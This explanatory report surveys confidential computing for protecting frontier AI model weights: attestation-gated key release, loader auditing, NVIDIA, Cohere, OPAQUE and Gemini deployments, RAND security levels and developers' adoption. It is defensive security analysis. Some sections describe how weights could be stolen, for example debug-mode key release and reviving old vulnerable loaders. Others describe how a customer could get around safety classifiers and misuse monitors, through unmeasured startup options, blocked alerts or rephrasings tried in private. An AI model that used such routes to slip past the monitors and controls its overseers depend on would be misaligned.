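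Wherever the key service runs, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every decryption. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the service offline and connecting it only when a loader needs the weights. A server that loads a model once and then runs for days needs the key for a few minutes at most, so the service could stay offline nearly all the time. Recovery after a crash would be slower, particularly if a person has to approve each connection.

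### Who checks the loader

The loader holds the owner's weights and the users' prompts in plaintext at the same time. The owner needs to know that it won't copy the weights to the operator, users need to know that it won't store their prompts, and the operator has made promises to both. Attestation proves only which program is running, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that every party must be able to read the loader's source code.

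Anthropic and Pattern Labs suggest two forms of ownership for the code. The model owner and the operator can share it, which lets both of them check it, but users have to trust them. They can also publish it as open source so that users can audit it too.

Auditing the source code is not enough, because the compiled program that the machine runs might differ from it. Someone who breaks into the build environment can insert code that doesn't appear in the source. A party that builds the loader alone could do the same. An operator could add a function that leaks weights, and an owner could add one that records prompts.

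A reproducible build removes most of this doubt. It turns the same source into exactly the same file every time, whoever runs it. One party builds the loader and publishes it, and the others build it themselves and compare hashes:

hash of the owner's build = hash of the operator's build.

If the hashes match, they discard the extra copies and put the measurement of the published loader in the key service's policy. The owner can then trace the program that receives the key back to the source code the owner has read.

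Every stage of the build must be reproducible. A typical loader goes through a compiler, then a tool that makes a container image, then another that packages the image for the TEE. If any of these tools writes the current time into its output, two builds of identical code will have different hashes. The white paper names Bazel, an open-source build tool, as one that can produce reproducible images for Google's Confidential Space.

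When a fully reproducible build isn't possible, an auditor can use tools such as BinDiff to compare the compiled program with the source. The parties can also adopt a loader that a third party has built and others have already checked. Pattern Labs and Anthropic caution that somebody still has to confirm that those checks happened and can be trusted.

Matching hashes don't help if everyone uses the same corrupted tools, because all the builds will contain the same malicious code. The white paper cites a 2016 conference talk on SGX that showed build tools being downloaded from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them. It recommends vetting every tool, starting from an empty base image, and adding only the libraries the loader needs.

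On an H100, even a careful owner can't fully meet the audit requirement, because the core of CUDA and the GPU's firmware are closed source. The parties have to trust NVIDIA about what that code does.

### Failures the design can introduce

Flaws in a CPU or GPU affect every system built on it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give a separate list of mistakes an owner can make even when the hardware has no such flaws. An attacker can exploit most of these mistakes without opening the server.

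The simplest attack uses debug mode. If the key service releases the DEK to a loader in debug mode, an attacker can start the approved loader in that mode and read the weights as the loader decrypts them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that if weights can be decrypted in debug mode, someone can probably decrypt them outside the TEE as well.

The risk from retired loaders is harder to notice. Suppose version 1 of a loader has a bug that lets a malformed input take control of it. The owner fixes the bug in version 2 and adds the new measurement to the key service's policy, but forgets to delete the old one. The operator can then start version 1 on genuine hardware, where it passes attestation with valid signatures and receives the key. The operator sends it the malformed input and takes the weights. The white paper calls this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". Owners can defend against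 it by removing a loader's access as soon as they retire it.

Policies can also be too broad from the start. A single rule that accepts decryption requests from a source other than the loader gives that source the weights. If the list of services that the loader may contact through its tunnel includes any it doesn't need, an attacker who takes over the loader has more ways to send the weights out.

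The inference code is another source of risk. It parses prompts, which may come from an attacker, and includes clients for TLS, the key service and DNS, the system that looks up network addresses. The operator can pose as the server that any of these clients contacts and send replies designed to exploit a bug. If the loader's TLS client fails to check certificates, the operator can impersonate the key service and manipulate the exchange, which the white paper calls "potentially devastating". The operating system inside the VM and libraries such as PyTorch also have flaws. Any one of these flaws could give an attacker control of a loader that still has the approved measurement.

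This last group is the hardest to eliminate, because a fast inference server is a large program that changes often. The white paper's ideal of a small, stable loader conflicts with the patches to vLLM and SGLang that recovered much of the speed lost in confidential mode. An owner who adopts each improvement has to review and approve each new version and withdraw the old one.

### Stolen ciphertext

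A thief who copies the encrypted weights can keep them until a way to decrypt them appears, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". That might be a break-in at the key service, a mathematical advance against the cipher, or a quantum computer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list such theft as a separate risk, which is in some tension with their earlier advice that encrypted weights can have weaker protection.

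If the owner re-encrypts the weights with a new DEK after a thief copies the encrypted files, the old DEK still decrypts the thief's copy. If the owner also destroys every copy of the old keys, a later break-in at the key service won't help the thief decrypt that copy, but an advance in breaking the cipher still would. An owner should therefore also restrict and log access to the encrypted files.

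Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but didn't name the algorithms. An advisory that week from the US National Security Agency (NSA) names only public-key methods, which are used for signatures and for agreeing on keys. Nothing public therefore points to a threat to weights encrypted with AES, though a thief who had both the encrypted weights and a recording of the key release might recover the DEK from the recording. Attestation signatures could be more exposed, because Intel signs TDX reports with a 256-bit elliptic curve, and Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that such curves are probably broken or much weaker than believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, answers that the advisory's list matches the NSA's older guidance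 and doesn't reveal which algorithms are affected.

### Training and links between accelerators

The design protects weights only while a model is answering requests. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an insecure backup of the weights would defeat it. They exclude training, fine-tuning and research on a model's internals, although all three need access to the weights.

Developers normally train a model outside a TEE, so a plaintext copy of the weights exists before the owner encrypts them. The white paper mentions two remedies for models that need the strongest protection. The owner can harden the training servers and destroy the plaintext once the encrypted version is ready, or train the model inside a TEE and encrypt it there, so that even the owner's staff never have direct access to the weights. The paper doesn't explain how to build a system for training inside a TEE. Such training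 would probably be expensive for a frontier model, given the slowdowns measured on eight GPUs and the lack of a direct protected route between servers.

The white paper also treats the accelerator as a single device attached to a host. It excludes connections between accelerators, such as NVLink and the server-to-server network InfiniBand. An owner who followed the design exactly on eight H100s would therefore still have plaintext traffic on NVLink.

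## Running a developer's secret weights on a customer's hardware

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design works with any operator, including a cloud company with no particular interest in the model. A customer that runs the model in its own data centre is a harder case, because it controls the servers and could stop paying the developer if it had a copy of the weights.

Customers still have reasons to want this arrangement. NVIDIA mentions keeping sensitive data in a place they control, relying less on metered access to a developer's service, and making costs predictable under heavy use. Neither of the two usual ways of getting a model protects both the customer's data and the developer's weights. If the developer serves the model from its own machines, the weights stay secret but the customer has to send its data there. The customer can keep its data in-house by running a model whose weights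 anyone can download, but then the weights are already public.

### NVIDIA's reference architecture

NVIDIA has published a blueprint for combining the two, *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines* (last updated June 1, 2026). It covers one arrangement, in which a model answers requests inside a single confidential VM with the CPU's and GPU's protections on. A companion NVIDIA document divides keys and data in the same way for Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers.

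The developer encrypts the model and delivers it to the customer's site. A confidential VM starts there, proves what it is running and receives the decryption key, in much the same exchange that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe. The model then processes the customer's data on site, and the developer sees neither the prompts nor the answers.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a chapter of the blueprint, sets out what each party controls and what the others must keep from it. One company can fill several of these roles. For example, a customer with its own data centre may be both data owner and platform operator.

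| Party | Controls | Must not have |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider (the developer) | Weights, contents of the VM image, encryption of the model, key-release policy | Access to the customer's systems, stored data or operational logs |
| Enterprise data owner (the customer) | Approved users, what data goes in, what the system logs and keeps | Unencrypted weights, model keys, details of the model |
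| Platform operator | Host, firmware updates, network, storage, starting the VM | Unencrypted weights, model keys, the VM's decrypted memory |
| Key-release authority | Reference values, the verifier's policy, the key service | Administration of the host or VM, by default |
| Confidential-computing software provider | Startup software, attestation client, measurement tools | Model keys, unless it also runs the key service |
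| Application developer | Gateway, handling of prompts, user permissions | Unencrypted weights, model keys |

The customer therefore holds no key to the weights. The developer writes the rules for releasing the key, and the key-release authority applies them.

NVIDIA leaves open who the key-release authority should be. If the developer runs the key service, the customer cannot restart the model without the developer's cooperation. If an outside company runs it, both sides have to trust that company. If the customer runs it, the customer's administrators could change the policy and release the key to any program. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats the architecture does not stop.

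This arrangement also puts the customer's data at risk. The developer supplies the VM image, so the customer has to pass its most sensitive data to a program it did not write. The customer cannot inspect the program's memory, because the barrier that hides the weights also hides what the program does with the data. NVIDIA acknowledges that the architecture does not protect against a malicious image from the model provider, or against an application that records the prompts it receives.

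The customer's main defence is its control of the network, which lets it block every connection from the VM except the ones both sides have agreed on. But the VM has to reach the key service, usually over an encrypted connection that the customer cannot read, and a dishonest image could leak data through it. A careful customer would therefore limit how much the VM can send to the key service and when.

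Reading the program's source code would help more. In their earlier white paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that everyone must be able to read the code that handles the weights and prompts. NVIDIA argues that the parties can usually manage without unrestricted access to each other's code if they agree on signed software, measured builds, permitted network paths, logging rules and a key-release policy. It concedes that high-assurance deployments may still need source review, an outside audit or reproducible builds, especially where the code handles customers' data, as it does for nearly every customer with a reason to use the architecture. Measured builds prove that the program is the one both sides agreed on, but a customer who has never seen the source has little basis for agreeing to it.

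NVIDIA lists the following attacks that the architecture should and should not stop.

| Should stop | Does not stop |
|---|---|
| A host administrator reading the VM's memory | A malicious VM image from the model provider |
| A thief taking unencrypted weights from a disk | Flaws in the inference software inside the VM |
| Someone extracting keys from a VM's ordinary secret storage | An application that logs prompts or answers |
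| Ordinary debugging and administration tools attached to the workload | A compromised attestation or key-release administrator |
| Cloud or data-centre staff using their normal privileges | Side channels, physical attacks and denial of service |

With confidential computing, a customer who wanted the weights would have to mount an attack like TEE.fail rather than copy a file. This protection may be enough against a company that fears lawsuits and has no hardware laboratory, but a developer should not rely on it against a hostile government that buys its own servers.

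The reference implementation uses software from Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, and Fortanix, a security company. NVIDIA provides startup settings for both SEV-SNP and TDX. It also provides an example validation on the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, a GPU that a developer is unlikely to choose for its largest models. The example shows that the parts work together, but not how the design performs on a server with eight B200s.

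### Confidential Bare Metal

In the reference architecture, the platform operator runs the host, and the CPU hides the VM from the host. On October 21, 2026, NVIDIA announced an alternative called Confidential Bare Metal, in which the developer takes over an entire server. In the cloud industry, "bare metal" means a physical machine used by a single tenant, without the provider's hypervisor.

According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, developers of frontier models can use NVIDIA's bare-metal option for confidential computing on dedicated servers that belong to cloud companies or other businesses. Hardware isolation, attestation and access control protect the model and data, and the developer manages its own software. On its product page, *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA offers the option to "AI labs and model owners", who operate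 and verify the machines themselves. The infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary.

With a confidential VM, the operator controls the hypervisor, the most privileged software on the server, and the CPU has to keep it out of the VM. A bare-metal server has no hypervisor, and the developer installs the operating system, which becomes the most privileged software. The operator still controls the building, network and power supply, and it had access to the server's firmware before the developer did. Attestation would therefore have to cover the machine from the first firmware that runs onwards, since altered firmware could compromise everything that starts after it.

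Neither NVIDIA's page nor the news report explains how the server protects the CPU's memory. SEV-SNP and TDX isolate virtual machines from a host, and it is unclear what replaces them when there is no virtual machine. A model owner would need to know whether the hardware encrypts that memory or only prevents other software from accessing it. Without encryption, someone with a probe on the memory modules could read the weights as they load, without first stealing a signing key.

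The arrangement also shifts control of the server from the customer to the developer. A bank that hands over a server this way no longer administers it, and the bank's prompts go to a machine that the developer runs. The product seems better suited to a developer that rents capacity from a cloud company it doesn't fully trust, although NVIDIA presents it as a way to deploy models on premises.

NVIDIA describes Confidential Bare Metal in the present tense, alongside its confidential VMs and containers, but gives no release date and names no developer that runs a model on it. Sina reports that the AI company Cohere "plans" to build it into its hosting service, and that Google Cloud is extending support to its A4X Max machines, which use NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 racks. In the announcement, NVIDIA also extended its confidential computing in general to the Grace Blackwell NVL72 rack and to eight-GPU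 Rubin servers with x86 processors. Sina names CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale as clouds that support NVIDIA's confidential computing, but they may not all offer the bare-metal form.

### Cohere's Model Vault

Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells models to businesses, uses much of the same hardware for a different purpose. Its Model Vault service gives each customer a separate deployment of Cohere's models. On September 16, 2026, the company added an encrypted version that hides the customer's prompts and answers from Cohere itself (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). The encrypted version costs no more than the standard one.

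The model runs in a confidential VM under TDX or SEV-SNP, with an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. The customer's software checks the attestation result and then encrypts each request with a key generated inside the TEE. Cohere's *Security Model* explains that the load balancer therefore carries only ciphertext. Cohere, the cloud provider and the software that manages the machines cannot read the requests either.

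According to Cohere's *Supported Models*, the encrypted version runs on infrastructure that Cohere manages in the United States, with regional serving in the European Union and Canada. The customer does not own the servers or have access to the weights, so Cohere does not need the TEE to keep the weights from the customer. In its security model, Cohere promises to protect prompts and responses but makes no comparable promise about weights. The TEE should keep the cloud provider from reading the weights while the model runs, but this protection does not cover how Cohere stores them or releases their key.

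Cohere also describes encryption more carefully in its document than in its publicity. According to the document, the confidential VM encrypts CPU memory, the GPU "runs in confidential-computing mode", and the link between them carries ciphertext. Manoj Govindassamy, a director at Cohere, told Kerner that data "remains protected throughout the hardware path, including in memory", and Kerner adds that decryption happens only at the point of processing. That does not match the H100 or B200, whose memory is unencrypted.

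Outsiders cannot yet check everything. Cohere describes its build process, container policy and container images as open source and auditable. But Kerner reports that Cohere has not yet released the full serving software, though it plans to. That release would let independent auditors confirm that the software doesn't log or leak data. Even then, some firmware from the hardware and cloud companies will stay closed. Kerner also found it unclear whether verification happens once, when the environment starts, or on every request, although Govindassamy said that every inference returns an attestation report.

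### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In the same month, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE addressed the developer's side of the problem with its Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that lets a developer set conditions for decrypting its weights after they leave the developer's servers. Imran Siddique, the company's chief platform officer, says that it "protects the model from the customer", while existing products protect the customer from the model.

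*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a standard in which the protected program first asks a key broker for a single-use challenge. The CPU, and the GPU if the developer requires it, then produce attestation evidence that ties together the challenge, a measurement of the program and a temporary public key. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness before it encrypts the weights' key for that program. The challenge serves as the nonce missing from Pattern Labs and Anthropic's outline.

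A developer can also withdraw access later, if the conditions change, by refusing to release the key again. The refusal takes effect only when the program next requests the key, so a server that already holds the decrypted weights could keep using them. To end access sooner, the developer would have to build the program to request permission at intervals and erase the weights if it receives none.

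OPAQUE released the standard as a developer preview, with a software kit and 91 public tests. The company says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Azure and Google Cloud. It is unclear from that description whether any single machine supplied both the CPU and the GPU evidence, the combination a model owner needs.

The public demonstration proves much less than OPAQUE's own run. As Pogorelec points out, it runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python program, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder for the key. The 91 tests also rely on made-up certificate authorities, and they skip the cryptographic check of GPU evidence. Passing all of them confirms that the code follows the protocol's logic, but not that a particular server protects the weights. OPAQUE acknowledges that a valid signature might come from a key that an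 attacker has extracted from the hardware.

### Gemini on customers' premises

Google is the clearest example of a frontier developer putting secret weights on hardware at a customer's site. Google Distributed Cloud lets organisations run Google's cloud software in their own data centres. In April 2026, NVIDIA announced a preview of Gemini, Google's main family of models, on Google Distributed Cloud with Blackwell GPUs. A month later, NVIDIA said that Gemini 3.0 was available in preview on Dell PowerEdge XE9780 servers and that NVIDIA Confidential Computing secured it.

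Sachin Gupta, a vice-president at Google Cloud, described the product as a way to use AI agents without giving up security or speed. IT-Online reports that customers get assurance that nobody can view or change their prompts or fine-tuning data, and that the technology also protects the Gemini models from unauthorised access. Fine-tuning makes it harder to separate Google's secrets from the customer's, because the resulting weights derive from both Google's model and the customer's data. NVIDIA's reference architecture covers only inference, so this problem does not arise there.

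These announcements confirm that on-premises Gemini uses confidential computing, though the product was still in preview. They do not explain who runs the key service, which software the attestation covers or whether the customer can verify it.

At the same event in May, NVIDIA said that SpaceXAI would also bring its latest models to Dell's on-premises systems with the same protection, and NVIDIA now lists the two companies among its customer examples. It also lists Deepgram, which makes speech models and works with Fortanix. NVIDIA writes that their arrangement keeps weights and audio "encrypted throughout active inference", but the GPU computes on plaintext.

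| System | Main secret protected | Hardware | Status | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's reference architecture | Weights and customer data | Customer's | Published design with a Fortanix implementation | NVIDIA gives its own example validation |
| Confidential Bare Metal | Weights and data | Cloud company's or customer's | Announced October 2026; no release date on NVIDIA's page | None cited |
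| Model Vault, encrypted version | Prompts and answers | Managed by Cohere | Available since September 2026 | Customers can check attestation; full code release planned |
| Weight Custody Manifest | Weights | Any that meets the developer's conditions | Developer preview | Public tests use synthetic evidence |
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | Weights and customer data | Customer's | Preview, as of May 2026 | None cited |

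### Tying safeguards to the weights

A developer that serves a model from its own machines can run classifiers on prompts and answers, look for patterns of abuse across many accounts, have its staff read suspicious conversations and close the account of a user who seems to be building a weapon. It loses most of these options when the model moves to a customer's site. Under NVIDIA's division of roles, the customer decides who may use the model, what the system logs and whether the developer gets any prompts, outputs or telemetry.

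Attestation offers a partial substitute, because it can make the weights unusable without the developer's safeguards. Suppose the VM image contains a safety classifier and an inference server that accepts requests only through the classifier. The developer puts the measurement of this image, and no other, in the key-release policy. A customer who removes the classifier produces a different image, so

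measurement of the altered image ≠ approved measurement,

and the key service refuses to release the key. The customer can still start the altered image but has only encrypted weights to load into it. NVIDIA's architecture leaves room for this, since the developer decides what goes into the image. A developer that publishes its weights has no such control, because anyone can run them without the filter.

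The measurement has to cover everything that affects the safeguards, including settings, environment variables and startup arguments, which can all change what a program does. The security company Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI system and identified incomplete measurement as a major source of vulnerabilities (cited in Gloria Z, 2026, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*). If a startup option turns the classifier off and the measurement leaves that option out, the customer gets the key and an unfiltered model without breaking any cryptography.

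A correct measurement at startup also does not guarantee that the classifier keeps running, because an intruder in the VM could switch it off later. Tinfoil, the company that measured overhead on B300s, reduces this risk with a small program that runs before anything else. The program enforces a configuration file covered by the startup measurement, collects the GPU's attestation and adds the result to the CPU-signed report. Gloria Z also recommends leaving out everything the VM does not need, such as remote login and package managers, because each gives an intruder a way to alter the running system.

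Usage limits are harder to enforce than filters. If the software counts requests in the VM's memory, the customer can reset the count by restarting the VM. If it saves the count on disk, the customer controls the disk and can restore an earlier copy. An expiry date has a similar weakness, because a hostile host can give the VM a false time. The developer could instead have the key service count requests, for instance by granting a fixed number with each key release. The VM would then need regular contact with a service outside the customer's control.

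The developer also has to replace the approved image whenever someone finds a way around the classifier, but the customer can delay the update by leaving the old VM running. The customer can try thousands of phrasings in private until one gets past the filter, whereas a developer running the service itself might notice the failed attempts. The customer also keeps the model's answers and could use them to train its own copy, which no control over the weights prevents.

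### Monitoring for misuse inside the TEE

Gloria Z proposes putting the monitoring inside the TEE, so that software checks for abuse and no person has to read the conversations. Gloria Z wrote the June 2026 post as a fellow in the technical governance programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, but the post does not necessarily represent MIRI's views. It is mainly about international agreements to restrict dangerous AI, under which inspectors would need to check what data centres run, but the same mechanism could serve a developer and a customer.

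Every request would have to pass through the safeguards before reaching the model. Classifiers inside the TEE would scan for signs of misuse and send anything they flag to a second private AI system, which would make the moderation decision under its own attested rules. Access controls could work without identifying users. For example, a user might present a cryptographic proof from an outside identity checker that they are old enough, without giving a name or birth date. The software would also record metadata and computing use for each run and periodically add a summary to a tamper-evident log.

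An auditor would examine the software once, then use attestation to confirm that each machine runs it. The auditor would check how the system handles data without needing to see the data. Gloria Z argues that this answers people who think preventing misuse requires mass surveillance, or that private AI services are too dangerous to allow.

The proposal's other main attraction is that companies would build much of the machinery for their own commercial reasons. Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil have already designed AI services around TEEs because customers want privacy. A customer's software checks attestation before it sends a prompt, and an auditor can use nearly the same procedure to check for safeguards. Gloria Z admits, however, that a company gains little from making its system withstand the most extreme attackers.

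The monitor creates a conflict over trust between the developer and the customer. NVIDIA warns customers about images that log their data, and a monitor reads every prompt and writes a log. The customer would want to inspect the monitor's code to check that the log contains only what both sides agreed on. The developer may not want to show that code, because someone who knows exactly what a classifier looks for can evade it more easily. Gloria Z raises a related question about secret models. An auditor might be able to keep weights and prompts hidden by treating them as numbers that go through a known calculation. But real inference software is complicated, and a partial view may not be enough to judge whether it follows the rules.

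The monitor can refuse a request on its own, but an alert has to cross the customer's network, and the customer can block it. The developer could make the software stop working unless it receives regular confirmation that its reports have arrived. That would give the customer a reason to leave the connection open, but the model would then depend on an outside link, and a site with no internet connection could not use it. Even a summary report can reveal something about the customer's business, so the two sides would have to negotiate its contents. The automated monitor will also sometimes be wrong, and if no person may read the conversation, a customer with a legitimate reason for an unusual request has nobody to appeal to.

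Gloria Z identifies a larger gap for international agreements. Attestation shows what one VM is doing, but the operator can start a second VM without any monitoring, and the first cannot detect it. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations per second, and the operator hides 1% of them. The hidden GPUs together perform

100 × 10^15 = 10^17 operations per second,

and reach 10^24 operations, a limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Inspectors could look for hidden work by measuring power use and network traffic, by repeating randomly chosen calculations, or by demanding quick answers that a GPU can give only if the declared model is in its memory. Gloria Z regards the problem as unsolved.

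This gap matters much less to a developer that only wants to control its own model. The customer can start a second, unmonitored VM, but the key service will not give that VM the key, so the weights stay unusable there. The customer could run another model on it, but that would be a matter for governments, not the developer.

A stolen attestation key removes this advantage, because the thief could run the model with no filter, limit or monitor. Gloria Z calls physical attacks on the memory wiring fairly easy for a state that controls its own data centres, and considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem. Every party to an agreement would have to trust a few chip makers with the keys behind attestation. As a remedy, Gloria Z favours open chip designs that outsiders can inspect, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, although factories and supply chains would remain hard to check.

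## How far frontier developers use confidential computing

A frontier developer's weights may be in customers' data centres, but they are also on its training clusters, its researchers' systems and the cloud servers behind its public products. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) described how well a developer would have to defend its weights against attackers of different strengths, and called for confidential computing only for those at the upper end. It drew on published evidence and interviews with more than 30 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies.

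### RAND's five security levels

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. Experts scored how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5, and RAND defined one security level (SL) for each class. RAND generally introduces a defence against an attack at the lowest level whose class of attacker scored above 1 for that attack.

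| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some measures that start here |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted interfaces to the weights, two approvals for sensitive code |
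| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights |

Confidential computing starts at SL4 and also applies at SL5, because each level includes everything below it. A developer can therefore aim to stop criminal groups and industrial spies without using a TEE.

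The experts disagreed more about the higher security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement and was feasible in the near term, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

RAND does not want a developer to depend on it alone. SL4 requires four independent layers of security, each strong enough to hold if the other three fail, and SL5 requires eight. A TEE could supply one layer, and a hardware limit on how fast data leaves the protected servers could supply another. RAND suggests a limit of about 5% of the weights' size per year. For a 1,000 GB model, that allows

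1,000 GB × 0.05 ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1,600 bytes per second,

or about 400 tokens per second at four bytes each. A single H200 produced more than 3,000 tokens per second in Yin and Wang's tests. Such a limit suits stored weights and internal research better than a busy public service, and RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether it was practical. A TEE doesn't restrict how many answers a model can give, which makes it more attractive for public products.

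### RAND's three conditions on current GPUs

A system can use confidential computing and still leave its weights exposed, so RAND sets three conditions. The TEE must resist physical attack. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the TEE and never leave it. The TEE must run only signed code that was specified and audited in advance, and that code may output only the model's response.

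| Condition | H100 | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| Resists physical attack | No. HBM and NVLink carry plaintext, and NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks | No. The GPU can encrypt NVLink, but its HBM still holds plaintext and NVIDIA's exclusion remains |
| Key originates and stays in the TEE | Depends on the owner's key service; in the usual design the key comes from outside | Same |
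| Runs only audited, signed code | Partly. NVIDIA signs the firmware and the owner approves the VM's software, but outsiders cannot audit NVIDIA's closed code | Same |

RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs failed the first condition. TEE.fail later showed that an attacker with physical access to a server can cheaply exploit the weakness on the CPU side, and Blackwell servers still depend on a confidential VM running on the CPU. A developer can partly compensate by guarding its own data center, but not if the data center is run by a company it distrusts.

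The second condition rules out the common arrangement in which a key service elsewhere sends the key after attestation. An owner could meet this condition by running the key service in a TEE, but that has the difficulties described earlier. No H100 or B200 server meets all three conditions as sold.

### A draft standard for SL5

Since March 2025, a non-profit called the SL5 Task Force has been working out how developers could reach the highest security level by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), focuses on measures that take years to prepare. Its threat model is an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion.

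Under the draft, developers would keep their most dangerous models in "Weight Enclaves", groups of servers that are each housed at a single site, on a network with no outside connections. The AI chips inside would do much of what an H100 relies on the CPU to do. Each chip would control which memory the host can reach, keep its keys in a secure component that the host cannot read, and encrypt its traffic to other chips. It would also need tamper protection wherever it holds plaintext, including its memory and arithmetic units.

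Thiergart and colleagues find that Blackwell falls short because its memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE in the CPU and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. NVIDIA's firmware enforces the GPU's memory firewall, but an attacker who breaks into the confidential VM gets the session keys and can still take the weights.

The draft also requires protection against harmful combinations of approved operations. For example, one operation might copy data into a working buffer and another might send that buffer out as an answer. Each is harmless in normal use, but a hostile host could run them in an order that sends out weights. Checking each operation's signature would not prevent this.

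The draft suggests two remedies. The chip's firmware could check that operations run in an approved order. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes the CPU from the trusted area, does this for another type of AI chip. Alternatively, the developer could merge many small operations into a few large programs and verify that no combination of them leaks data. This doesn't need the chip maker's help, but it may complicate the developer's software.

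Developers must request new chip features while the chip maker is still planning the design. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether suitable chips will be available in time. They thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, for contributing, but these contributions don't commit either company to the standard.

### The public record by developer

The evidence of developers' own use of confidential computing falls into four grades: research, stated intention, partial use, and confirmed use to protect frontier weights. Partial use means a preview, or a service that protects something other than the weights.

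**Anthropic** has published the most relevant material. Its white paper with Pattern Labs is research, while its formal commitments mainly describe the security results it aims for and the attackers it defends against. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which contains these commitments, includes a standard called ASL-3 that aims to make Anthropic's models harder to misuse and their weights harder to steal. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company put that standard into effect. ASL-3 covers attacks by criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and some insiders. These are roughly the attackers in RAND's SL3, for which RAND does not call for a TEE.

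Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists seven ambitious security projects that the company was considering in February 2026, including a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout the research and development of its models. In April it chose two others, one to simulate working under extreme security with isolated networks and one to check that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. The list suggests that Anthropic had not adopted confidential computing for all of its model development by February, but it doesn't show what the company used to serve customers.

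By October, Anthropic had built prototypes for both projects. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) says it plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". This plan does not imply confidential computing, because isolation keeps attackers away from a machine, while a TEE protects the weights from someone who already controls the machine. The output check resembles attestation, but it detects altered or substituted weights and does not keep them secret. The company also added goals for the physical security of its data centres and platform security, with a target date of July 2027.

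Anthropic's clearest public case for the technology came in June 2026 from Jason Clinton, its deputy security chief. Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that he told an industry conference that frontier developers need TEEs to protect their weights across many kinds of data centre. The report does not say that Anthropic was already using TEEs in this way. One participant in an online discussion of Anthropic's security wrote that, as they understood it, the company's weights already run in a locked-down TEE, but cited no source.

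In May 2024, **OpenAI** called for GPUs whose identity can be verified and that keep weights encrypted until the weights reach the chip. It presented this more as a direction for industry-wide research and investment than as a plan with a schedule. The company has also said that its long-term roadmap includes encrypting ChatGPT messages on the user's device, so that even OpenAI cannot read them. That plan covers conversations and doesn't specify how OpenAI would protect the model.

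**Google** comes closest to confirmed use of confidential computing for frontier weights, through the preview of Gemini on customers' premises described earlier. Google's Private AI Compute, a cloud service meant to keep users' data private, runs on the company's own TPUs.

**Meta** uses TEEs in Private Processing, which provides AI features in WhatsApp without giving Meta access to users' messages. The company designed the service to protect users' privacy, so it is weak evidence of how Meta stores or serves its most capable models.

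NVIDIA announced that **SpaceXAI**, formerly xAI, would bring its latest models to customers' own servers with the same protection as Gemini.

Cohere, a smaller developer, uses NVIDIA's confidential mode to hide customers' prompts. Apple built its Private Cloud Compute on its own chips and, according to Converge Digest, is extending it beyond its own data centres.

| Developer | Evidence | Grade |
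|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Design with Pattern Labs | Research |
| Anthropic | Feasibility study listed in February 2026, not among the projects chosen in April | Research, proposed only |
| Anthropic | Clinton's speech | Stated need, weaker than a stated intention |
| OpenAI | Call for GPUs that receive encrypted weights | Stated intention, without a date |
| OpenAI | Encryption of ChatGPT messages on users' devices | Stated intention, for conversations |
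| Google | Gemini on customers' premises | Partial use, in preview |
| Meta | Private Processing | Partial use, for messages |
| SpaceXAI | Models on customers' premises | Stated intention, announced by NVIDIA |
| Cohere | Encrypted version of Model Vault | Partial use, for prompts |

This evidence doesn't show whether any developer serves its best model to the public from H100 or Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode. Anthropic removes details from its public roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers about its defences, and other developers have the same reason to withhold details. But policymakers cannot tell from these statements whether confidential computing protects a particular frontier model.

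### The dispute over cloud insiders

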